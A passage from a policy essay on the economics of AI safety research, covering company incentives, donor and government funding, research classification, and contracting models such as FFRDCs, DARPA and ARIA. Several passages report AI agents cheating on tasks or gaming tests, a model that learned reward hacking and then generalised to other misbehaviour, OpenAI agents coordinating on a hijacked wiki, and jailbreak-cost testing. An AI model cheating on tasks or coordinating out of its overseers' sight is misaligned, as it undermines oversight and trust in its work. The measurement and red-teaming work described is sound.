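Amodei also believes that competition can spread safety measures without a law, which he calls a "race to the top". Companies can copy safety methods that a rival publishes, and they also compete for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. It works less well for precautions that recruits and customers can't see. Amodei admits that a race to the bottom is also real, and that a leading safety company speeds up the whole field.

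It is hard to tell how much companies spend on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public, but that phrase could describe very different budgets. Safety spending is also hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. Some of the cost of safety does not appear in a research budget. For example, Anthropic has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by only two or three days.

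Donors can fund researchers who have nothing to sell. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, more than the whole of Britain's £27 million Alignment Project. Later that year the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but for health as well as protection against AI risks. Much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it will have the most to give when OpenAI is doing well. A field that relies on a few donors is also vulnerable if one of them loses money or interest.

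Private organisations also publish safety tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. One set measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Other tests measure how easily people can trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons.

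Anyone can read these results for free, so Gray Swan is supplying a public good. It also benefits, because the tracker advertises its paid services. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and AI companies sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its autumn hacking contest, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. A tester in this position might hesitate to embarrass a customer. The poor score for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash is some evidence that Gray Swan has not held back, but outsiders can't fully check its work because it keeps the questions private.

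In July, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published a smaller comparison of how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two models withstood the testing, while the defences of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already used, so the companies with weaker defences could evidently have done more with known methods. Private testers can expose such neglect, but they can't order a company to correct it.

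### Government failure and company failure

Some economists think that the case for government action often unfairly compares real markets with ideal governments. Harold Demsetz made this criticism of Arrow's argument for public research funding in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), arguing that the useful comparison is between markets and governments as they actually exist. Public choice theory, which James Buchanan helped to found, explains why governments fall short of the ideal by assuming that politicians and officials respond to incentives as business people do. Politicians want to win elections, and officials may want larger budgets or a quiet life. A small industry that gains a lot from a rule will lobby for it, while millions of people who each lose a little will hardly notice.

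A public programme for AI safety could fail in all these ways. Politicians might favour research that produces announcements before an election, or send the money to their own districts. Officials will be blamed if they approve a model that later causes a disaster, but few people will blame them for delaying a useful one. Government action can also be erratic. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, some AI executives who had backed Trump's promises of deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown on AI worse than anything President Biden had proposed. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but a company can hardly plan its safety spending around rules that change without warning.

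AI companies' safety teams answer to the people they are meant to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A government can break its promises too, but voters and legislators can usually see its budget.

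Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public (Moody, 2026). Liability and insurance depend on such information, because courts can't award damages and insurers can't raise premiums for accidents they don't know about.

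Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could endanger everyone. Employees can resign and speak out, but they then lose their access, and critics can question their motives. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and set off new demands for AI reform, Sacks suggested the resignation had been "orchestrated".

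## How much of AI safety research is a public good

Supporters of public grants usually think of AI safety research as knowledge, while people who want companies to pay for it usually think of it as part of making a product. Others use "AI safety" to mean a world without an AI catastrophe. These are different kinds of good, so an argument for taxpayer funding can work for one but not another.

### Safety knowledge, safe products and a world without catastrophe

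A method for detecting when a model is lying becomes a public good once researchers publish it, because any number of developers can use it. Secrecy or a patent could restrict its use, but Blomquist and colleagues expect these restrictions to be temporary, partly because AI researchers usually post their papers and code publicly.

Producing safety knowledge uses rival resources, such as computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and paying customers, starting with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. A chip running a safety experiment can't serve customers at the same time, so the company gives up income to produce the knowledge. If it publishes the results, its competitors get them for free.

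A safe product is more like an uncongested toll road. The company can refuse to serve people who don't pay, and one customer's use takes little from the others until computing capacity runs short. Customers will also pay for reliability. Trout gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. A company that solved this problem would have a large advantage over its competitors, so AI companies have reason to work on it without a subsidy.

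Competition may still produce the wrong amount of this work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. An agency that trains its own chatbot to make fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others. Because part of its gain is profit the others lose, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The developer's safety training helps every agency, but the developer has to bargain with each one over the fee and gets only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety standard raises spending, though a strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so these results apply only to ordinary product failures.

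The absence of a catastrophe is fully a public good. If a pandemic never starts, everyone is spared it, including people who paid nothing to prevent it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes an economy in which AI agents may divert computing power from useful work to something their owners did not authorise, such as gaming a test. As agents across the economy divert more computing power, a loss that hits everyone becomes more likely. Investors allow for this risk when they decide what AI capacity is worth, but each treats its probability as fixed, because no single investor can change it much.

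As a hypothetical example, suppose that a loss shared across the economy would destroy $2 trillion of output, and that a firm making up 0.1% of the economy could spend $5 million on checks that reduce the probability of that loss by 0.001 percentage points. The checks would save the economy $20 million on average, but would save the firm only $20,000.

In Pinter's model, persuading every firm to check its agents more would not necessarily help, because wages would rise, making the agents' useful work less profitable and partly undoing the gain. But people could be better off if all firms together shifted a little spending from AI capacity to checking. Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents divert relatively little for now, though this is weak evidence because nobody measured the diversion.

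Avoiding catastrophe is a public good, but the things that help to prevent one may be private goods. A lock on a freezer of smallpox samples protects the whole world, yet the lock is a private good that any laboratory can buy. Each kind of safety research therefore has to be assessed separately to see whether it is a public good.

### The Oxford and Carnegie paper

Blomquist and colleagues published the fullest discussion of this question in March 2025. They examined whether it helps to call AI safety a global public good, as several international groups had begun to do. The 16 researchers came from the University of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and several other institutions, and they did not all agree with every point.

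Those groups defined the good differently. Senior Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 emphasised safety protocols and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the same month, emphasised scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report launched in Shanghai emphasised the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included knowledge, standards and the capacity to use them. Blomquist and colleagues respond by separating the core good, such as AI systems that people can control, from the tools that help supply it. A tool can be rival or excludable even when the core good is neither.

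They argue that companies underinvest in safety because each pays for its own safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. They extend this argument to governments. A state may hesitate to spend heavily on safety if it fears that a rival will put the same money into offensive AI or economic advantage. Both states could then neglect safety, although both would be better off if neither did.

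The paper is mostly conceptual and does not measure the shortfall. As evidence of one, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples of safety problems, about as many experts wanted higher priority, but fewer wanted "much more". This suggests that the experts thought catastrophic risks were especially neglected. However, the survey measures only opinion, and researchers may favour more money for research in general.

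Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the public-good label could weaken accountability. At present many people expect a few leading companies and states to make advanced AI safe. If safety becomes the whole world's responsibility, those companies and states can more easily present their own failures as everyone's problem. Companies might also fund less research if other people expect them to pay for it and give the results away. Blomquist and colleagues propose building on local and national rules first, as countries did with nuclear and aviation safety, so that it stays clear who is responsible for what.

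This danger is real but avoidable, because a government can pay for shared knowledge without excusing anyone from responsibility for harm. A state can fund research on why dams fail and still make a dam's owner pay for a flood. Likewise, it could fund open research on deceptive AI and still hold a developer liable for releasing a deceptive model. It is harder to avoid discouraging private funding, since a company that expects public money next year has a reason to delay its own spending.

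The paper's other main concern is the "safety-capability paradox". Many safety measures need advanced AI to work, and research on them can make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be separated from capability research, including tools that detect harmful content, incident procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. They count technical alignment research and reliability improvements among the work that is entangled with it.

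The paper does not draw this line consistently. One passage describes interpretability as research that could enable riskier uses of AI, and another describes it as work that can credibly be separated from capabilities. Testing appears in both lists, depending on how advanced the AI in the test must be. This probably reflects the field fairly, but it means a funder can't tell from the name of a research area which side of the line a project falls on.

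### Classifying the research

Companies' publications give some idea of which safety research they will fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, 24% were about interpretability, and 11% were about tests of dangerous abilities and similar evaluations. Only 3% were about "safety by design", which seeks new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example because a mathematical proof limits what they can do. None was mainly about the risks of several AI systems interacting.

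Delaney and colleagues explain much of this pattern by whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Safety by design does little for current products and may take many years. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. The count misses unpublished work and some relevant papers, including Google DeepMind's tests of how AI systems cooperate, so an area with a low count may still be getting attention.

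The following table sorts safety research by the kind of good it produces.

| Research | Kind of good | Who gains | Can the finder keep it private? | Would a company fund it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and published methods | Public good, once published | All developers and the public | Yes, until publication | Some methods, but little long-term theory |
| Interpretability tools | Public good if open, club good if not | Developers, testers and scientists | Yes | Partly |
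| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Club good, because some questions must stay private | The public, regulators and developers | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not hard enough tests |
| Training that makes a product reliable | Club good | The company and its customers | Usually for a time | Yes |
| Model security | Private good with benefits for outsiders | The company, and anyone a thief might harm | Yes | Up to the value of its own likely losses |
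| Findings too dangerous to publish | Fits none of the usual categories | Defenders, unless attackers learn of it | Only until someone else finds it | Sometimes, while testing its own models |

Interpretability is rated "partly" because its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that good papers help a company recruit researchers, and that a better understanding of models may help engineers improve them. But a company might also fear that better tools would lead to regulations requiring their use. Universities can do some of this research well because it does not always need the largest models.

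Companies need tests of dangerous capabilities to know whether they can release a model, and regulators may require them. But a company may prefer an easy test, since a failure would delay its product. Trout cites news reports that leading companies rushed these tests or ran them only after release. Publishing a test's method lets others judge how demanding the test is, even if the questions stay private.

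A company will protect its model weights from competitors because a theft would cost it sales. It has less reason to pay for protection against the harm a thief might do to other people. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion, the company would bear only a tenth of the total cost.

Companies sometimes publish research that their commercial interests would seem to discourage. Delaney and colleagues thought that few companies would deliberately build misbehaving models to study, partly because the results might encourage regulation or help to prove negligence in court. They found only one such paper, but noted that Anthropic might continue anyway. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did publish such an experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Other developers could use that finding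 for free. The table describes incentives, but the people who run a company may care about other things too.

### How human feedback became a product method

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that became part of a product. People often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, which is a problem for alignment, so in 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried having people judge the system's behaviour instead.

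A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second AI system learned from many such choices to predict which behaviour people would prefer. The researchers then trained the robot to score well on those predictions. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

This research had little immediate commercial value. DeepMind belonged to Google, but OpenAI was still a non-profit that depended on donors. At that stage the research would have been a good candidate for a public grant, since it addressed a general problem and anyone could read the result.

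OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Without this training, a language model predicts what text is likely to come next, so it may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI's staff and contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and training on those rankings made it much better at following instructions. In 2022 people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

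The same change had made the model safer in some ways and more valuable, because it was less likely to insult users and more likely to do what they wanted. Companies then had good reason to refine the method themselves, and Trout describes much of the later work as marginal improvement of an established technique. By the time Delaney and colleagues counted papers, human feedback was the largest category.

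The commercial success probably also increased the danger that the research was meant to reduce. A more useful chatbot earns more money, which can pay for larger models and attract competitors. It is hard to say how much of the AI boom came from this one method, since companies were also increasing computing power and data, but the effect was unlikely to be small.

Training on human feedback also did not solve the original problem. It teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of, and people may approve of a wrong answer when the subject is too hard for them to check. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments while a person judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that were ready to use and to do less work on speculative ones such as debate. A subsidy for ordinary training on human feedback would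 now mostly pay companies for work they already do, but there is still a case for publicly funding research on what to do when human judgement fails.

This kind of overlap also makes it harder to set rules for safety spending. Gan tested rules that fix in advance how much computing power a company must give to safety research. Committing to such a rule before anyone knew how well safety research worked had little downside, unless the research also made models more capable. In that case, a regulator would need to know the size of that effect, because it would change the downside of each rule.

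### Findings too dangerous to publish

Safety knowledge normally becomes more valuable to society as more people use it, but a dangerous finding may become harmful when one more person learns it. The usual test of rivalry doesn't capture this harm, because an attacker who learns of a weakness makes the knowledge worth less by acting on it, without taking it away from the defender.

The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a good example. According to the joint statement that Anthropic published, the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, perhaps because the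 dates would help others judge how hard the work had been.

A company can evidently decide whether to publish or withhold each finding separately. Anthropic withheld the weaknesses but had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, a branch of mathematics that underlies some of the newer encryption standards. According to the statement, the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

Secrecy gives only temporary protection, because the two companies found their weaknesses separately and a third group could do the same. The statement endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. That is a good argument for looking for weaknesses early, although the companies have an interest in making it. It is a weaker argument for publishing every detail, because delaying publication by even a few months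 would give banks and governments time to change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Cryptography was a fairly easy case because people could switch to a replacement without learning how to exploit the flaw. Some AI findings allow a similar compromise. A researcher who discovers a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions for a virus can tell the developer, wait for a fix and then publish. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days to fix them before publishing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive safety advances through trusted intermediaries, which could warn every affected developer.

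This does not work when nobody can make the fix, as with copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Delaney and colleagues think that research on resisting attacks is especially likely to stay unpublished, because the details could help attackers. The public record may therefore understate a company's security research, and outsiders can't easily tell a company that is hiding good work from one that has done very little.

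A company that withholds a model also prevents research that outsiders might have done on it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports alarm among the companies' staff about models the public has not seen. Keeping such a model private may be the right decision, but then only the company and anyone it gives access to the model can check its reasons.

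### Matching the money to the research

Research that makes a product sell better generally needs no subsidy. If companies still do too little of it, as Tsoy's model suggests a developer might, a minimum standard would make them pay for more. Companies should also pay for most of their own security, although the law may have to require more than they would choose, and they may need the state's help to defend against foreign spies.

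Grants suit theory and early methods, because many people can use the results and no company can charge most of them. Governments already fund this kind of work. Delaney and colleagues note that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had put £59 million into research on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. Grants also suit open interpretability research, especially where it has no clear use in a product.

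Tests of dangerous capabilities fit the infrastructure model better. Many developers can use the same tests, but an operator has to protect the questions and resist pressure to make them easy. A one-off grant could pay someone to write a test, but not to keep it secret and up to date for ten years.

The defence model best suits dangerous findings, at least when a government can warn potential victims or organise a repair. Where no repair is possible, it may be better not to do the research. For example, a project to discover whether AI can design an unstoppable virus might succeed, and its main product would then be the design. The state would learn of the threat, but it would also have to keep the design secret indefinitely.

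The strongest objection to this sorting is that one project often belongs in several categories. An interpretability team might publish a theory, build a tool that also helps engineers fix a commercial product, and find a way to switch off a model's safeguards. A government can't know in advance which of these it is paying for. Companies would also have a reason to describe product development as basic safety research, a practice critics call "safety-washing".

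The objection is convincing against permanently labelling a whole team or research area. It is weaker if the funder classifies individual results and costs. In this example, the government could pay for the published theory and for making the tool usable by outsiders, while the company paid to apply it to its own product. The grant could require the team to show any dangerous result to a named official or independent body before publishing it. The funder could also review its classifications every year or two, since work on human feedback changed category within five years.

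Funders can check some claims against evidence. Blomquist and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many supposed safety tests rise with a model's general ability. If a score improves whenever companies build a stronger model, they will probably improve it without public help. Grants would be better spent on problems that stay the same or get worse as models become more capable. This check is harder to manipulate than a project's title, but it is imperfect because a safety method might work only on very capable models.

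Some spending will remain impossible to classify. Gan notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Reviewers would have to read the plans and talk to the researchers, and they would sometimes be wrong. Funding product work by mistake wastes money and may speed up AI development a little, but basic research that is wrongly rejected may never happen, because no company stands to earn much from it. Funders should therefore accept some doubt about how to classify a project if it will publish its results and has no obvious customer.

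## When the state should run research itself and when it should buy it

A government that wants to know whether an AI model could help someone make a virus can employ its own testers or hire a testing company. If officials could write down everything that makes a test good, the choice would hardly matter, because they could put the same instructions into a job description or a contract. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) develops a theory of the more usual case, in which the instructions leave a lot out.

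### Cutting costs and improving quality

Their theory concerns the manager of a facility such as a prison, a hospital or a testing laboratory. The manager can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, though the cuts usually lower quality. The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts or require the improvements, so the facility's owner decides whether to make them.

A contractor who owns the laboratory can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. But the contractor has to bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally.

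A manager employed by the government needs permission for either change, so the lost quality counts in the bargaining. But the manager has less reason to improve anything, because the government can hire someone else and still use part of the idea. If λ is the fraction of an idea's value that the government can't get without the manager who had it, the manager receives λ/2 of the net gain.

Suppose λ is a half, so the government manager receives a quarter. With effort worth $1 million, whoever runs the laboratory could find a way to drop its slow trials with human volunteers. That would save $5 million but make the results worth $4.5 million less. With effort worth $2 million, the same person could design a better test, worth $6 million more than it costs to run.

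| Gain in $ million | To a contractor | To a government manager | To society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the slow trials | 5 − 1 = 4 | ¼ × (5 − 4.5) − 1 = −0.875 | 5 − 4.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Designing a better test | ½ × 6 − 2 = 1 | ¼ × 6 − 2 = −0.5 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The contractor would design the better test and make the harmful cut, leaving society $3.5 million better off overall. The government manager would do neither, so contracting out is better here. But if the better test were worth only $3 million, designing it would earn the contractor $1.5 million for $2 million of effort, so the contractor wouldn't do it. The contractor would still make the harmful cut, so the government would do better to run the laboratory itself.

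The case for government production is strongest when cutting costs does a lot of hidden damage and innovation would bring little benefit. Hart and colleagues think this is roughly true of prisons, where a contractor can hire cheaper, less qualified guards without breaking the contract. They favour private companies for rubbish collection, because poor work does little harm, and for weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and the government can specify how a weapon must perform.

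Competition can also protect quality, but only if customers can recognise it. Hart and colleagues argue that parents can move a child from a bad school, while patients often can't tell that a hospital has skimped on their care. People reading an AI test report are more like the patients, because they often can't tell whether the tester cut corners.

### Testing, alignment research and dangerous findings

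A private contractor that tests models before release could save money in many ways without breaking its contract. It could ask fewer questions, use less skilled experts or give up early when a model refuses to help. The harm from poor testing would fall mainly on the public, which suggests that the government should run the tests itself. But tests have to improve as quickly as the models do, and private testers may be better at improving them.

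One solution is to divide the job between public and private bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine inspection systems, mostly American, in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help design the inspections, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

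Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could, under public supervision, run tests that need only a model's answers and audit a company's management and security. This fits the theory well, although the comparison covers only who does the work in each industry and doesn't measure whether the inspections succeed.

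Long-term alignment research is a better candidate for outsourcing. Nearly all its value comes from new ideas, and a team that does dull work wastes money but is unlikely to cause a disaster. Many teams can also compete, and other researchers can read what they publish. The bargaining in the theory is less realistic here, because it may take ten years to learn whether an idea was any good. Researchers therefore have to work for their reputation and the next grant instead of a share of the gain.

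The theory suggests that the state should store dangerous findings itself. A contractor could save money on guards or computer security, and nobody might notice until a theft. Innovation would matter much less. Hart and colleagues make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. A private owner could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid more. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a company to break its contract before acting.

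The store should probably not belong to an intelligence agency, which might want to use what is in it. The store would also give little protection if companies kept poorly guarded copies of their own discoveries, so companies would have to follow the same security rules.

### When nobody can judge the work

Hart and colleagues' theory assumes that officials can tell how good the work is, even if they can't prove it to a court. In AI safety, officials often can't tell at all, so the theory fits badly in this important respect.

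If officials did not realise that dropping the slow trials made the results worse, the government manager would receive a quarter of the apparent $5 million saving, or $1.25 million. That is more than the $1 million of effort, so the manager would propose the cut and officials would approve it. Officials would not recognise the better test either, so a contractor would not expect to be paid for it and would not design it. Both arrangements would then produce the harmful cut and no improvement.

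A government therefore needs ways to check the work, whoever does it. It could have another team repeat a sample of the tests, or give testers a model that officials know has a dangerous ability and see whether the testers find it. Both checks require skilled officials. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that public bodies in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for AI audits.

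Officials must also be willing to act on what they learn. Hart and colleagues describe a New Jersey detention centre that a company called ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials who worked there. Several months before a riot at the centre, an officer complained about it, and the company encouraged the service to reassign the officer. The service did not do all it could to enforce the contract.

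Hart and colleagues also assume that the contractor has no other customers, but an AI testing company may depend on the developers whose models it tests. The theory leaves out the pride many scientists take in their work, so a government laboratory with an important mission might be more inventive than the theory predicts.

### Arrangements between a ministry and an ordinary contract

Governments have developed several ways to combine public control with outside skill.

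| Arrangement | Who owns the facilities and equipment | Who hires the researchers | Who picks the problems | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory or federally funded centre | Usually the government | The contractor | The sponsoring agency, often with advice from the laboratory | The laboratory, subject to its contract and secrecy rules |
| DARPA | Mostly the contractors | The contractors | DARPA's programme managers, with their directors' approval | Usually the researchers for open basic research; other work may need DARPA's approval |
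| ARIA | The contractors | The contractors | ARIA, not ministers | The contractors, after giving notice |
| Prize or purchase commitment | The competitors | The competitors | The funder sets the goal, and competitors choose their methods | The competitors, unless the rules require them to disclose or withhold the method |

The best-known contractor-operated laboratories in the United States belong to a legal category called federally funded research and development centres. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 of them, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports that they received $31.3 billion of federal research money in the 2025 fiscal year. The system began in the Second World War, when many people thought the government was too inflexible to recruit enough scientists. The contractors are still exempt from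 many federal limits on pay and hiring, which would help a centre compete with AI companies for staff.

An agency can set up such a centre only for a long-term need that its own staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The centre may see sensitive government data and companies' confidential information. In return, it must be independent, avoid conflicts of interest and tell its sponsor everything it does. It can't use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, although Gallo notes that this ban doesn't cover its parent organisation. An AI testing centre would need a stricter rule, since a parent company that sold AI systems would have an interest in its rivals' secrets.

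Contracts last up to five years, and agencies can renew them repeatedly. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Repeated renewals give researchers stability that most grants lack, but a sponsor may find it hard to replace a poor contractor after so long.

These centres also show that a government that owns a laboratory must still decide how closely to supervise it. In 2013, three think tanks complained that hundreds of Energy Department employees were regulating laboratory managers and slowing routine decisions. In 2022, government auditors found too little supervision at the Pentagon, whose research office did not receive yearly information on how well its centres performed.

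The form would suit model testing fairly well, because a centre can have access to company secrets and is free to pay competitive salaries. Every defence spending bill since 1993 has barred the Pentagon from creating new centres, but a civilian agency could sponsor one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already sponsors a centre.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs no laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) put DARPA's budget at roughly $3 billion a year and its staff at more than 200, including 100 programme managers. These managers, who usually stay three to five years, create programmes, choose projects and end those that disappoint. Unlike their counterparts at the National Science Foundation, they don't have to consult a panel of outside scientists.

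This partly solves the problem of vague contracts. A programme manager who understands the research can stop paying for bad work without proving in court that it is bad. But the arrangement depends on the manager's judgement, and DARPA has funded research into telepathy as well as the early internet. The Congressional Research Service also reports concerns that managers recruit their successors from their own networks, and that their short terms lead DARPA to repeat earlier work.

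Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works in a similar way. Under the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) with DSIT, its sponsoring department, ARIA chooses its own programmes, recruits its own staff, and decides when and how to announce its work. Its work on mathematical guarantees of safety is part of its Safeguarded AI programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

ARIA's template *Research Contract Agreement* (2024) lets researchers keep the equipment they buy and own the patents and other rights to their results. They must tell ARIA before they publish, 30 days ahead where practicable, so that it can discuss whether to apply for a patent first. ARIA can change what it wants from a project after a review, or end the contract with 60 days' notice. That flexibility is useful in a young field, but it could discourage a team from starting research that needs ten years.

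ARIA is also exempt from Britain's freedom of information law, although it publishes the names of most of the people and organisations it funds. Such a body needs strict rules about its leaders' other jobs. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote a letter objecting to the plan of ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, to stay on while working for Anthropic. The letter called this "a clear conflict of interest", since much of ARIA's research involves AI.

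With a prize, the government pays only after someone succeeds. DARPA offers prizes of up to $10 million. A competitor who cuts corners is less likely to win, so the funder doesn't have to supervise anyone's spending. But competitors must find the money to start. If ten equally good teams pursue a $10 million prize, each can expect to win $1 million on average and has little reason to spend more than that. A prize may also go unclaimed, as happened in DARPA's rocket launch contest, which ended in 2020. Three teams qualified for the final, but only one competed, and it called off its launch because of a technical fault.

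An advance purchase commitment is similar, except that the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers received the money only for doses they supplied. A government could promise to buy a device that proves which AI model a data centre is running, provided it meets a published standard.

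Both methods need a clear test of success. A prize could work for finding dangerous behaviour that the organisers had hidden in a model. It would work badly for "solving alignment" because judges would have no reliable way to tell whether anyone had done it.

### Promoting AI and judging its safety

The US center belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. A body in that position might hesitate to call a leading company's model unsafe, especially if ministers or agency heads had just announced a deal with the company. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

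A separate safety body would not have this conflict, but it might lack the access and skill to do the job. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the British institute access to new models before release, or action when its assessment differs from a company's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and pays less than the private sector. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill also has a reason to avoid offending them, even if it has no duty to promote them.

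The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the British institute an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. It opposes turning the institute into a regulator, because the institute could then lose its reputation as a trusted technical adviser. Companies might share less with an organisation that could punish them, but if nobody can compel them to cooperate, a company with something to hide can refuse.

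The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that US industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body would have easier access to company expertise, but the companies might gain too much influence over it.

A better arrangement would put testing and enforcement in separate bodies, neither responsible for promoting AI. The testing body could be a federally funded centre or an independent institute, with a legal right to examine models and enough money to pay skilled staff. A regulator would use its results to decide whether to restrict a model. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public testing with both taxes and industry fees. The fees should be compulsory and should not depend on the test results.

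## What past government science programmes show

Governments have tried most of these arrangements before, in programmes that built the atomic bomb, flew people to the Moon, tested nuclear reactors and sequenced the human genome. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues for studying several precedents together, because none is a perfect analogy for AI. Five questions help show which lessons might transfer: whether anyone could define the goal, whether the state had the expertise, whether it had private rivals, whether it shared the results, and how anyone could tell if the programme had succeeded.

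### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project had to build an atomic bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home alive. Both goals could be stated in a sentence, and it would be clear whether each had been met. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and hundreds of millions of people watched the first Moon landing on television in July 1969.

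The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo, in 2008 prices. At their peaks, the two programmes took about the same share of the economy, and the Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people and Apollo about 400,000.

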